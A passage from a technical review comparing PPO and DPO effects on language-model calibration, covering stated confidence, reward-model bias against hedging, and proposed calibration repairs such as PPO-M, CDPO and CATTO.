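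Accuracy could also account for much of the difference. In the human evaluation, the PPO model solved 62.0% of GSM8K problems and the DPO model 59.2%, and the PPO model also scored higher on the other three accuracy tests. A lead of that size could easily produce a 1.3-point gap in the top bin.

The calibration figures are also hard to reconcile. Abas and colleagues give DPO an overall ECE of 0.101, or 10.1 points, which is more than the largest gap in the table. ECE is an average of these gaps, so it can't normally exceed the largest one. Gaps in opposite directions may have cancelled when they merged ten bins into four, or the averaging across tasks may have differed. Either way, the table is weak evidence that PPO preserves calibration better.

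The closest comparison of PPO and DPO on the models' own probabilities measures how spread out those probabilities are, not how well calibrated they are. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) examined publicly released models from one training pipeline that had separate SFT, DPO and PPO versions. It measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in a text. In a story-writing test, the branching factor fell from 2.35 after SFT to 2.17 after DPO and 2.19 after PPO. The two methods concentrated the probabilities by almost the same amount, and SFT had already caused a larger drop than either.

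Iterative DPO avoided part of the decline, which is consistent with the idea that some of DPO's sharpening comes from lowering the probability of responses the current model wouldn't write. But stories have no right answers, and a narrower choice of words doesn't necessarily mean the model is more confident in factual claims.

*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) came close to the missing experiment. It trained models with both PPO and DPO, and found that DPO reached a given reward with less divergence from the starting model. However, it measured ECE only for the DPO models. In place of a direct comparison, the paper offers a theorem that limits how much ECE can rise as a model moves away from its starting point:

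rise in ECE ≤ average of 2 × √(2 × KL)

The limit is too loose for this to favour DPO. When confidence rises from 70% to 90% and accuracy stays at 70%, the theorem allows ECE to rise by 0.98, nearly five times the actual rise.

Ivison and colleagues released PPO and DPO models that would allow a more direct test, but a search found no published calibration measurements for them.

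## What happens to the confidence that models state in words?

Models usually state slightly higher confidence after PPO or DPO than the SFT models they came from. In the closest comparison, which started both methods from the same SFT model, the average ECE of stated confidence was 0.401 after PPO and 0.395 after DPO. That SFT model already claimed about 95% confidence, so neither method could raise its confidence much. The increase under both methods probably comes from the preference data, which rarely reward a model for expressing doubt about a wrong answer. Adding preference comparisons that reward such doubt reduced overconfidence under both methods.

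### Stated confidence after PPO and DPO

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) first tested released versions of a Llama-3-8B model before and after PPO, and of Tulu-2-7B before and after DPO. Each model answered CommonsenseQA questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The SFT models used a fairly wide range of ratings, while the PPO and DPO versions mostly gave ratings near the top of the scale. The pattern was similar on five other tests.

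Those two pairs differ in base model and training data, so they can't show which method has the larger effect. The results for Mistral-7B allow a closer comparison, because both models started from OpenHermes-2.5, an SFT version of Mistral-7B. Leng and colleagues trained it with PPO and also tested a DPO model that Nous Research had made from it. For the results in the table, the models gave an answer and a rating without written reasoning.

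| Test | ECE: SFT | ECE: PPO | ECE: DPO | Accuracy: SFT | Accuracy: PPO | Accuracy: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.095 | 0.097 | 0.085 | 88.2% | 89.0% | 89.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.163 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 77.4% | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.331 | 0.334 | 0.291 | 57.0% | 58.3% | 61.8% |
| Professional Knowledge (from MMLU) | 0.413 | 0.430 | 0.432 | 50.3% | 49.9% | 49.1% |
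| Object Counting | 0.508 | 0.501 | 0.515 | 49.1% | 49.9% | 48.5% |
| GSM8K | 0.863 | 0.868 | 0.870 | 9.0% | 9.7% | 8.9% |
| Average | 0.396 | 0.401 | 0.395 | 55.2% | 55.7% | 55.7% |

The averages for PPO and DPO are practically the same. They differ by 0.006, and each has a sampling error of about 0.005, given roughly 800 to 2,700 questions per test. The only large difference is on TruthfulQA, where DPO's ECE was 4.2 points lower than PPO's and its accuracy was 3.6 points higher. The higher accuracy therefore explains most of the difference in ECE.

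When the models reasoned in writing before answering, the average ECE was 0.342 after SFT, 0.337 after PPO and 0.329 after DPO. DPO again had slightly higher accuracy than PPO, 63.9% against 63.4%.

Stated confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were right. Without written reasoning, average AUROC was 0.550 for the SFT model, 0.540 for PPO and 0.553 for DPO, all close to chance.

This is only a partial comparison of the two algorithms. Leng and colleagues ran PPO on 20,480 prompts, with a reward model they had trained on about 80,000 public preference pairs. Nous Research trained the DPO model on different data and with different settings. The difference in data could hide a real difference between the methods. But the result agrees with the token-probability comparison by Xie and colleagues, in which GRPO and DPO left a model almost equally overconfident on multiple-choice tasks.

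### Accuracy gains hide the rise in confidence

Leng and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that PPO worsened calibration, with higher ECE and lower AUROC than SFT. They compared PPO with SFT 24 times, using two models, six tests and two prompts. ECE was higher after PPO in only 11 comparisons, and AUROC was lower in 15. For Llama3-8B without written reasoning, ECE fell on four of the six tests, and accuracy rose on all four.

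ECE improved because accuracy rose. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy gives its average confidence. If it is underconfident in some bins, the sum is a little too high. By this estimate, PPO raised stated confidence in all 24 comparisons, including the 13 in which ECE fell.

The same calculation can be done for DPO, because Leng and colleagues also tested a Llama3-8B model that a Princeton group had trained with DPO. The table shows each model's average change from its own SFT version, in percentage points.

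| Model and method | ECE | Accuracy | Estimated confidence | Estimated confidence, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PPO | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Llama3-8B, PPO | −1.5 | +2.6 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| Llama3-8B, DPO | −2.5 | +5.9 | +3.4 | +1.0 |

In the first three columns, which cover answers without written reasoning, DPO raised confidence less than PPO for Mistral and more for Llama. However, the two Llama models started from different SFT models, and the Princeton SFT model was much less accurate (43% against 51%). With reasoning, all four increases were close to one point.

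Most of the overconfidence was present before preference training began. The SFT models' estimated confidence without reasoning was already 94% to 95%, while their accuracy was 43% to 55%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that some overconfidence exists even before post-training. Across their six models, the average ECE for stated percentages was 0.39 in the pretrained versions and 0.55 in the post-trained versions, or 0.61 with the chat format. These values are high partly because the researchers asked each model to rate all four options, including the wrong ones.

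Models' bias towards their own answers also raises their stated confidence. In the same tests, the bias added an average of 18 percentage points to stated percentages and 27 points on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

Studies of models' internal activity also suggest that preference training amplifies something already present in pretrained models. The activity patterns that Miao and Ungar used to change stated confidence worked in instruction-tuned models even when taken from the pretrained versions. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated stated confidence to a small set of internal components that are largely insensitive to whether the answer is right. Adjusting only the ten most influential components improved calibration considerably. The paper suggests that post-training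 may strengthen this mechanism, but it studied only instruction-tuned models, so it can't show how much each training stage contributes.

### Reward models favour high confidence scores

Leng and colleagues suspected that PPO raises stated confidence because reward models give higher scores to confident responses. They tested this with RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. They added a prompt asking for a confidence rating and appended a random rating to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low.

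The models tested were ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B. A DPO model can also score responses, because β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] acts as an implicit reward. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the response named in the first column.

| Response scored higher | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen over rejected, no ratings added | 92% | 75% |
| High rating over low, same chosen response | 97% | 60% |
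| High rating over low, same rejected response | 87% | 59% |
| Rejected with high rating over chosen with low rating | 59% | 36% |

The second and third rows compare identical text, so only the rating can explain the preference. A random number often reversed ArmoRM's ranking of a good and a bad response. The bias was much weaker in the DPO model.

That gap depends on the prompt, so it doesn't show that DPO is safer. When Leng and colleagues removed the request for a rating but left the ratings in place, ArmoRM favoured high ratings on 61% of chosen responses and 53% of rejected ones. For Tulu-2-DPO-7B, both figures were about 62%. All 15 models they tested favoured high ratings when the prompt asked for a rating. Without the request, 13 still did so on both chosen and rejected responses.

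The two scores also have different meanings. A reward model's score shows what PPO would reinforce, whereas a DPO model's implicit reward shows what training has already changed. If the same response ends in either "9" or "2", the log-ratios for the shared text cancel, and the difference in implicit reward is

β × ( log[π(9)/π_ref(9)] − log[π(2)/π_ref(2)] )

where each probability is for the rating given everything before it. A positive difference means that DPO made "9" more likely relative to "2" than it was in the reference model. The 60% figure is therefore direct evidence that DPO usually shifted Tulu-2's ratings upwards, although its training data were not designed to teach ratings.

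### Where the bias comes from

The bias against expressing doubt starts with the people who compare responses. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the public datasets used to train one popular reward model. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. They didn't favour emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain", which were also slightly more common in rejected responses.

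The reward model greatly exaggerated this mild dislike. Zhou and colleagues gave it the opening words of answers to questions about capital cities. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies that people would prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time. The openings contained no answers, so the scores may be less extreme for complete responses.

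They found a matching change in GPT-3, whose pretrained and SFT versions used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF version did the opposite. They expect other training methods that use the same human feedback, including DPO, to inherit the bias. That feedback gives a model little reason to add "I'm certain", but plain statements are enough to mislead. In their user study, people relied on them nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

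Later reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. All five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they included "I'm not entirely sure". Adding the hedge to right answers cut the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

Some reward models link confidence to correctness. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels and noted which label each reward model scored highest. They then measured how well that label predicted whether the model had ranked the right answer first. The correlation ranged from about 0 to 0.35. They also found the direction in each model's internal activity that separated the confidence labels, and removed part or all of it. Removing the best amount raised one model's correlation from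 0.18 to 0.39, but removing too much reduced it to almost zero. They didn't train language models with the corrected rewards, so the effect on stated confidence is unknown.

### Does the reward bias reach the trained model?

Leng and colleagues' ordinary PPO runs are weak evidence that the reward model's bias toward high confidence ratings causes overconfidence. The training prompts never asked for a rating, so the reward model had few ratings to score. Any effect had to come indirectly, through confident wording or some other change in the trained model.

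The control runs are a better test. They used the same reward model but added a request for a confidence rating to 25% of the single-turn prompts. Llama3-8B's estimated confidence, without written reasoning, rose to 99.7%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary PPO and 94.1% after SFT. On GSM8K and Object Counting, ECE and accuracy added up to exactly 1 and AUROC was 0.5, as they would if the model rated every answer 10 out of 10.

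Mistral-7B's estimated confidence rose much less, from 95.8% to 96.6%. Leng and colleagues trained it with a learning rate one fifth as high and an initial KL coefficient five times as large, which may explain the smaller change. PPO can therefore turn the reward model's bias into nearly uniform certainty, but the size of the effect seems to depend on the training settings.

### Three repairs

PPO-M corrects the reward model before PPO begins. Leng and colleagues took preference pairs, added high and low ratings to both responses, and trained the existing reward model with this loss:

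loss = −log σ( r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low) ) − log σ( r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high) )

The first term rewards high confidence in chosen responses, and the second rewards low confidence in rejected ones. Neither term requires checking whether an answer is true. Where the datasets included quality scores, the researchers selected pairs with a large quality gap to make being chosen a better proxy for being correct.

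The correction reduced how often the Llama reward model favoured the high rating, from 97% to 64% of chosen responses and from 94% to 38% of rejected ones. Its ability to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones barely changed.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. The software removes the rating from the response, obtains a reward r̂ for the remaining text, and compares it with a running average, r̄. If s is the rating rescaled from 0 to 1, the final reward is

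r = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

Suppose the running average reward is 2. A reward of 3 becomes 4 if the model states a confidence of 10, and 2 if it states a confidence of 0. A reward of 1 becomes 0 with a confidence of 10, and 2 with a confidence of 0. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the response scores above the running average.

CDPO, or calibrated DPO, adds the two PPO-M terms to the ordinary DPO loss, using the implicit reward as r. Leng and colleagues started from models that others had already trained with DPO. As a control, they trained the same models further with ordinary DPO on chosen and rejected responses from the same dataset.

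The table averages the six tests, without written reasoning.

| Training | Llama3-8B ECE | Llama3-8B AUROC | Mistral-7B ECE | Mistral-7B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.411 | 0.545 | 0.401 | 0.540 |
| PPO with rating requests | 0.459 | 0.506 | 0.412 | 0.536 |
| PPO-M | 0.375 | 0.556 | 0.327 | 0.516 |
| PPO-C | 0.334 | 0.542 | 0.353 | 0.539 |
| DPO | 0.498 | 0.532 | 0.395 | 0.553 |
| More ordinary DPO | 0.488 | 0.538 | 0.325 | 0.541 |
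| CDPO | 0.329 | 0.579 | 0.264 | 0.609 |

All three repairs reduced average ECE. Average accuracy stayed within one percentage point of its level under ordinary PPO or DPO, so the improvement came from lower confidence. General quality also changed little. On MT-Bench, a chat test scored out of 10, Llama3-8B scored 8.00 after PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C.

PPO-M and PPO-C mostly lowered the ratings without making them more informative. Leng and colleagues report higher AUROC for both, but when the models answered without written reasoning, the averages show little or no gain over ordinary PPO, and PPO-M lowered Mistral's AUROC. Lowering an overconfident model's ratings reduces ECE even if the model still rates its wrong answers as highly as its right ones.

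CDPO improved the ranking of answers, raising AUROC on all six tests for both models, but its effect on ECE was less consistent. On SciQ, Mistral's ECE rose from 0.085 after the original DPO to 0.097 after CDPO, whereas further ordinary DPO lowered it to 0.015. CDPO may have made the model underconfident on this test, since its accuracy was 89%.

### Why the repairs don't teach graded confidence

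The losses limit how informative the ratings can become. If annotators choose a certain kind of response in 70% of the pairs that contain it, the PPO-M loss is lowest when a high rating earns log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 more reward than a low one. Without a strong KL penalty, the best policy then gives a high rating nearly every time and switches to low ratings only for responses that annotators would reject more often than choose, as with the right-or-wrong reward that Xie and colleagues used. CDPO has the same optimal policy at the same β.

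PPO-C has a similar flaw. Its reward is linear in the rating, so the best rating is always 0 or 10. It also compares each response's score with the average over all prompts, so a correct but dull answer can fall below that average and earn more reward for a low rating.

These methods can still reduce overconfidence in practice, because training stops before the ratings reach the extremes. Teaching a model to give graded ratings would require a reward like the one in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments.

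### What the repairs reveal about the cause

The controls separate the effect of the rating comparisons from that of the algorithm. PPO-M and PPO with rating requests used the same prompts and algorithm, and differed only in the reward model. Correcting the reward model cut ECE by 0.084 for Llama and 0.085 for Mistral. CDPO and the extra round of ordinary DPO used the same starting models and dataset, and adding the rating comparisons cut ECE by 0.160 and 0.061.

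This is good evidence that both algorithms respond to what the comparisons reward. It doesn't prove that missing comparisons caused all of the original overconfidence, because a fix can work without reversing the cause. The SFT models were already highly overconfident before DPO or PPO training.

Ordinary DPO can also lower stated confidence. The extra round of DPO reduced Mistral's estimated confidence from 95% to 89% and its ECE from 0.395 to 0.325, while accuracy rose by less than one point. It barely changed Llama. So the effect of DPO varies with the model and the preference pairs, even when the loss stays the same.

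CDPO's larger gains don't show that DPO is easier to repair than PPO, because the experiments don't compare them fairly. CDPO trained the language model directly on responses with confidence ratings attached, while PPO-M used those responses only to train the reward model. PPO could then reinforce lower ratings only if the language model sampled them, which rarely happens when it almost always writes 9 or 10. If it gives a lower rating only 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that eight samples contain none.

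*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this as a general obstacle for reinforcement learning that rewards calibrated confidence. Its remedy, CalibSFT, first uses SFT to teach the model a wider range of ratings, with targets based on the model's own sampled answers. This improved both calibration and the ranking of answers across 16 benchmarks and several reinforcement learning methods. The same preparation might help PPO-M, and would make its comparison with CDPO fairer.

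## How far does DPO move calibration from its starting point?

DPO's measured effect on calibration varies: some models become clearly worse calibrated, some barely change, and some improve. A model that was well calibrated after SFT can lose more calibration than one that was already overconfident. The result also depends on what the model learns from the preference pairs and how closely the test resembles the training data. Most studies that measure one model before and after DPO don't include a PPO version, so they show the size of DPO's effect but not whether PPO would have harmed calibration more.

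### Calibration over meanings

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer rather than in one wording. They asked the model each question 50 times and grouped the responses that meant the same thing. Confidence is the share of responses in the largest group, and the model is right if that group's meaning matches the true answer. A model is calibrated over meanings if this confidence matches its accuracy.

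Nakkiran and colleagues explain why pretraining should produce this kind of calibration even though it doesn't directly optimize for it. Suppose that on some set of questions, a model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer, counting every wording, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the pretraining loss by about 0.023 nats per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce the loss. They then assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

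A model can easily learn an adjustment if it can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. It can usually do this when asked for a capital city, but not when it still has to work through a mathematics problem. To test this, the researchers trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 models to predict the models' own answers without the reasoning. Calibration was worst where the add-ons predicted poorly, which was mainly when the models reasoned in writing.

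Across more than 650 tests, nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered without written reasoning, whatever their size. Many chat models were miscalibrated, typically overconfident.

The theory also covers SFT, which minimises the same loss as pretraining, but not DPO or reinforcement learning. If a DPO model is 70% confident and 60% accurate, closing that gap doesn't necessarily lower the DPO loss. The theory therefore neither predicts nor rules out calibration after DPO.

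Nakkiran and colleagues separated the effects of the training stages by comparing the pretrained Mistral-7B with two released descendants, one trained with SFT and the other with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the pretrained and SFT versions were better calibrated. Because the measure pools all wordings of an answer, DPO must have changed how the model divided its probability among answers with different meanings, not just among wordings of the same answer. This is the clearest sign that DPO can harm the calibration of a reasonably well-calibrated model, although it comes from a single family of models with one training run per stage.

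### Small shifts in an already overconfident model

Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, found much smaller changes in Qwen3-4B. They trained it with SFT and then DPO, using five random seeds. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote about ten solutions to each question, and each preference pair favored a solution that reached the right answer over one that did not. The trained model reasoned in writing before giving a label, and its confidence was the probability of the label token.

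The tests were SNLI and ANLI (whether one statement follows from another), CommonsenseQA, TLDR (choosing the better of two summaries) and Reward Bench 2 (choosing the best of four responses). The table gives ECE in percentage points, so 25.19 means 0.2519. The model trained on the same task as the test in one set of runs and on MMLU in the other.

| Test | ECE, same task: SFT → DPO | Accuracy change | ECE, trained on MMLU: SFT → DPO | Accuracy change |
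|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 25.19 → 26.74 | +2.92 | 18.48 → 17.67 | +2.85 |
| ANLI | 24.66 → 24.72 | +0.88 | 17.38 → 23.25 | +6.30 |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.84 → 25.86 | +1.05 | 19.87 → 23.11 | +3.04 |
| TLDR | 28.10 → 28.51 | +1.63 | 33.51 → 35.06 | +3.00 |
| Reward Bench 2 | 21.68 → 19.41 | +2.50 | 39.83 → 40.60 | +5.62 |

When the training and test tasks matched, the changes in ECE averaged almost exactly zero. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points, so confidence probably rose by about the same amount. Adding ECE to accuracy, as for Leng and colleagues' results, gives an average confidence of roughly 93% after SFT and 95% after DPO. The SFT model was already so confident that DPO could raise its confidence only a little.

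Even the larger shifts are within the range of variation between seeds. On SNLI, the standard deviation of ECE across seeds was 6.1 points after SFT and 4.9 after DPO, so the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 3.5 points, more than twice the observed rise of 1.55. The appendix tables label these figures "variance", but the main text calls them standard deviations. If they are variances, the standard error is 1.5 points, which is still about as large as the rise. The improvement on Reward Bench 2 is at most 1.3 standard errors under either reading.

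For ANLI after MMLU training, the rise of 5.87 points is less than one standard error if the reported spread figures are standard deviations, but 2.7 standard errors if they are variances. Comparing SFT and DPO seed by seed might show whether the rise is more than noise, but Parikh and colleagues report only averages.

DPO seems to harm calibration more when the test differs from the training data. After MMLU training, ECE rose by an average of 2.1 points even though accuracy rose by 4.2, so confidence must have risen more than accuracy. By the same rough estimate, confidence rose by about 6 points, compared with under 2 when the tasks matched. One explanation is that DPO's sharpening carries over to a new task more readily than its improvement in accuracy.

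These results call for caution because the SFT model trained on MMLU chose the better TLDR summary only 24.7% of the time, about half the rate expected from guessing. It also scored below chance on Reward Bench 2. The model may have mishandled the answer format. If so, its ECE reflects that problem as well as its calibration.

Another experiment by Parikh and colleagues gives stronger evidence of harm. Each model wrote eight answers to each question, and the software kept the one with the highest confidence. Averaged over the five same-task tests, accuracy was 69.1% after SFT but only 66.5% after DPO. On ANLI and CommonsenseQA, the DPO model scored about 3.9 points lower than the SFT model, a gap more than four times the reported spread across seeds. Yet when each model gave a single answer, the DPO model was more accurate, at 70.0% against 68.2%. DPO left ECE nearly unchanged but made confidence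 less useful for choosing among the model's own answers.

### Adding a calibration term to the loss

CATTO, short for Calibration Aware Token-level Training Objective, is Parikh and colleagues' remedy. It adds a second loss to DPO that depends on the absolute probabilities of tokens, which the DPO loss leaves free. At each position in a training response, let c be the probability of the model's most likely token. The method estimates how likely that token is to be correct with

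z = σ(probability of the response's token − highest probability of any other token)

and adds this loss, averaged over the response and multiplied by 0.1:

z × (1 − c) + (1 − z) × c

For rejected responses, 1 − z replaces z. Suppose the model gives the next token of a response a probability of 0.90, and the second most likely token 0.05. Then z is 0.70, and the loss is 0.34 if the response was chosen and 0.66 if it was rejected. Training therefore discourages high confidence in the tokens of wrong solutions.

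The theoretical case for this loss is weaker than its empirical results. Parikh and colleagues start from the average absolute difference between confidence and correctness, which is always at least as large as ECE. But reducing that average can increase ECE. If a model is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident, its ECE is 0 and the average difference is 0.42. If it becomes 100% confident, the average difference falls to 0.30 and ECE rises to 0.30. The measure favours certainty, as a right-or-wrong reward does, so CATTO's benefit probably comes from how it treats rejected responses.

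CATTO had a lower ECE than DPO on every test under both kinds of training. Its average ECE was 21.2 points, compared with 25.0 for DPO, when the training and test tasks matched, and 22.2 compared with 27.9 after MMLU training. Accuracy was almost unchanged. Choosing the most confident of eight answers gave 76.2% accuracy with CATTO, nearly ten points more than with ordinary DPO. CATTO's confidence was therefore more informative as well as lower, though most of the calibration error remained.

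DPO also trained for longer, with six passes through its data compared with CATTO's two passes over 500 pairs. Less DPO training might have limited the damage to calibration, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because CATTO's average ECE was also about four points below the SFT model's. A version with a different calibration loss, also trained on 500 pairs, had an ECE of 22.1 points, close to CATTO's, so the exact formula may matter little. Running ordinary DPO on the same 500 pairs would show how much of the gain comes from adding any calibration term.

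### When DPO lowers ECE

DPO appeared to improve calibration slightly in experiments by Abas and colleagues. Average ECE fell from 0.112 after SFT to 0.101 after DPO, and the Brier score fell from 0.211 to 0.198. But accuracy also rose, from 52.3% to 58.7% on GSM8K and from 38.5% to 41.8% on open-ended factual questions, and these gains are more than enough to account for the lower ECE. As in their comparison with PPO, confidence came from a separate verifier and judge, not from the model's own probabilities.

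TUR-DPO gives less weight to unreliable preference pairs. It breaks each response into a small graph of claims and the links that support them, and repeats this three times with slightly different prompts. If the graphs differ, or a verifier's judgments of individual claims are uncertain, the pair's uncertainty u is high. The pair's weight is 1.2/(1 + u), limited to between 0.05 and 1. The method also rewards well-structured reasoning.

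TUR-DPO reduced ECE to 0.087. Removing the uncertainty weights raised it to 0.105, slightly worse than ordinary DPO, while removing the structure reward raised it only to 0.093. Most of the calibration gain therefore came from giving less weight to uncertain comparisons.

Abas and colleagues also reversed 30% of the preference labels at random, which raised ECE on GSM8K from 0.101 to 0.162 for ordinary DPO and from 0.087 to 0.124 for TUR-DPO. Both ordinary DPO runs used the same loss function, so the labels alone caused a change several times as large as the one between SFT and DPO. ECE probably rose mainly because DPO's accuracy fell from 58.7% to 42.1%. If confidence had stayed the same, ECE would have risen even more.

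### Models that catch fewer of their own mistakes

A model's confidence also affects whether it detects its own errors. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve GSM8K problems, then check each answer and give a verdict of PASS or FAIL. They trained one copy with DPO to prefer right solutions to wrong ones, and another to prefer right verdicts to wrong ones. The original model wrote all the responses in the preference pairs, and β was 0.1.

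| Measure | Before DPO | DPO on solutions | DPO on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.1% | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| Wrong answers marked FAIL | 67.8% | 44.7% | 46.3% |
| Right answers marked FAIL | 13.4% | 10.2% | 4.3% |
| All answers marked PASS | 77% | 85% | 89% |

The last row follows from the other three. Both kinds of DPO made the model accept its answers more often, including the wrong ones. The tests used only 350 problems for the first two models and 250 for the third, so the percentages for wrong answers are based on 59, 47 and 41 errors. Each drop in detected errors is a little over two standard errors, so the drops are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

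The original model was too strict overall, accepting 77% of its answers when 83% were right. After DPO on solutions, the two rates were closer, at 85% and 87%, but the model's verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Treated as a two-level confidence score, the verdicts had an AUROC of 0.77 before DPO and 0.67 afterwards. After DPO on verdicts, the AUROC was 0.71, and the model had become too lenient.

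A model can miss more errors because it needs stronger evidence before it writes FAIL. That could explain the results of training on verdicts, where false alarms fell by two thirds. If most of the answers in the training data were right, the preferred verdict would usually have been PASS, which would teach the model to be lenient. Nikazad and Ramanujan don't report what share of the answers were right.

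A higher threshold explains the other model's results less well, because that model missed many more errors while raising only slightly fewer false alarms. Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that training on responses marked as correct may teach the model to trust its own output in general. The errors that remained after accuracy improved may also have been harder to spot.

### Pairs that teach justified confidence

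DPO can make confidence more informative when the preference pairs show which claims warrant confidence. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to split long factual answers into separate claims, each with a confidence from 0 to 1. They first used SFT and a round of GRPO to teach the model the format and how to write relevant claims that a fact-checker could verify, then used DPO to train the confidence scores.

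To build the pairs, they took an answer the model had written and checked each claim against retrieved evidence. A larger language model then rewrote the confidence scores and the reasoning behind them, but kept the claims. They instructed it to score supported claims above 0.8, claims with inconclusive evidence about 0.5 and unsupported claims near 0. The rewritten answer became the chosen response and the original the rejected one. Because both made the same claims, the preference was mostly about confidence.

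The table shows the model before and after the DPO stage on two tests of long answers.

| Measure | FactBench | Biography |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of claims | 78.1% → 82.5% | 49.2% → 64.7% |
| ECE | 0.157 → 0.159 | 0.438 → 0.195 |
| Brier score | 0.200 → 0.214 | 0.446 → 0.266 |
| AUROC | 0.605 → 0.648 | 0.618 → 0.688 |

AUROC rose on both tests and on a third, LongFact, where it went from 0.598 to 0.656. On Biography, ECE fell by 24 points while accuracy rose by less than 16, so the model probably became less confident as well as more accurate. On FactBench, ECE barely changed and the Brier score got worse. A model that gave every FactBench claim a confidence of 82.5%, equal to its accuracy, would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.144, but an AUROC of only 0.5. This is why Liu and Wang give AUROC more weight.

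Liu and Wang also tried to train the confidence scores with GRPO, starting from the same model. The reward was based on the squared difference between each score and the claim's correctness. On FactBench, this lowered ECE to 0.136 but left AUROC at 0.602, so GRPO did better than DPO on ECE but worse on ranking. They explain that GRPO compares whole answers containing different claims, which makes it hard to tell how much of a reward is due to the confidence scores. This is only a partial comparison of the algorithms, because DPO also learned from a larger model's rewritten answers.

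Later reinforcement learning does not have to undo the gain. In a final stage, GRPO training rewarded accurate claims and excluded the tokens that expressed confidence from its updates. FactBench accuracy rose to 84.4%, ECE fell to 0.136 and AUROC rose to 0.667.

### Is the loss or the data to blame?

Liu and Wang's results show that the DPO loss doesn't always make confidence less informative. CDPO, which adds comparisons between high and low confidence ratings, also improved ranking. Ordinary preference pairs contain much less information about when confidence is justified. Pairs of right and wrong answers can improve accuracy, but they don't show how sure the model should be of an answer that is right 70% of the time.

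Better pairs change which answers gain confidence, but the loss and β still determine how much. As with CDPO, the optimum at a small β almost always gives a high score to claims that are right 70% of the time. The model can learn which kinds of claim are more reliable without learning the right score for each, which would explain why AUROC improved on FactBench but ECE did not.

The value of β could also explain why Abas and colleagues saw so little harm. TUR-DPO's default β is 2, twenty times the value Nikazad and Ramanujan used. If the ordinary DPO runs used the same setting, and two responses were equally likely under the starting model, a 60% preference for one would raise its share of their combined probability from 50% to only 55% at the optimum.

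The difference between the Mistral and Qwen results probably has more to do with the starting models and how the researchers measured confidence. The Mistral SFT model was fairly well calibrated over sampled answers, so DPO could make it overconfident. Parikh and colleagues read the label's probability after the Qwen model had finished its reasoning. By then the text usually points to one answer, so the label that fits the reasoning gets a high probability even if the reasoning is wrong. An SFT model measured this way starts out overconfident, and its ECE can stay almost the same while DPO changes how it chooses among its answers.

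All of this applies to PPO too, because it has the same optimum as DPO when the SFT model, the preference pairs and β are the same. A drop in calibration from SFT to DPO therefore measures the combined effect of the pairs, β and the algorithm.

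## Are released DPO models worse calibrated than released RLHF models, and can they be corrected?

Released models don't show that DPO damages calibration more than RLHF does. In the main comparison, three models labelled DPO have higher ECEs than one labelled RLHF, but the "RLHF" model's developers describe only supervised fine-tuning. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions can largely be corrected. Fine-tuning on 3,000 questions with their correct answers cut ECE from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07.

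### Four released models and how they were trained

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, tested four open models on 2,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). They prompted each model to answer with a single letter and measured its confidence as the probability of its top letter, after rescaling the probabilities of A to D to sum to 1. Three of these researchers also wrote the 2024 paper on preference collapse.

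| Model | Label in the paper | Training after pretraining | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | DPO | SFT, DPO, probably PPO | 62.3% | 0.195 |
| Olmo2-7B | DPO | SFT, DPO | 62.1% | 0.156 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | SFT, DPO | 63.3% | 0.201 |
| Vicuna-7B | RLHF | SFT | 43.4% | 0.142 |

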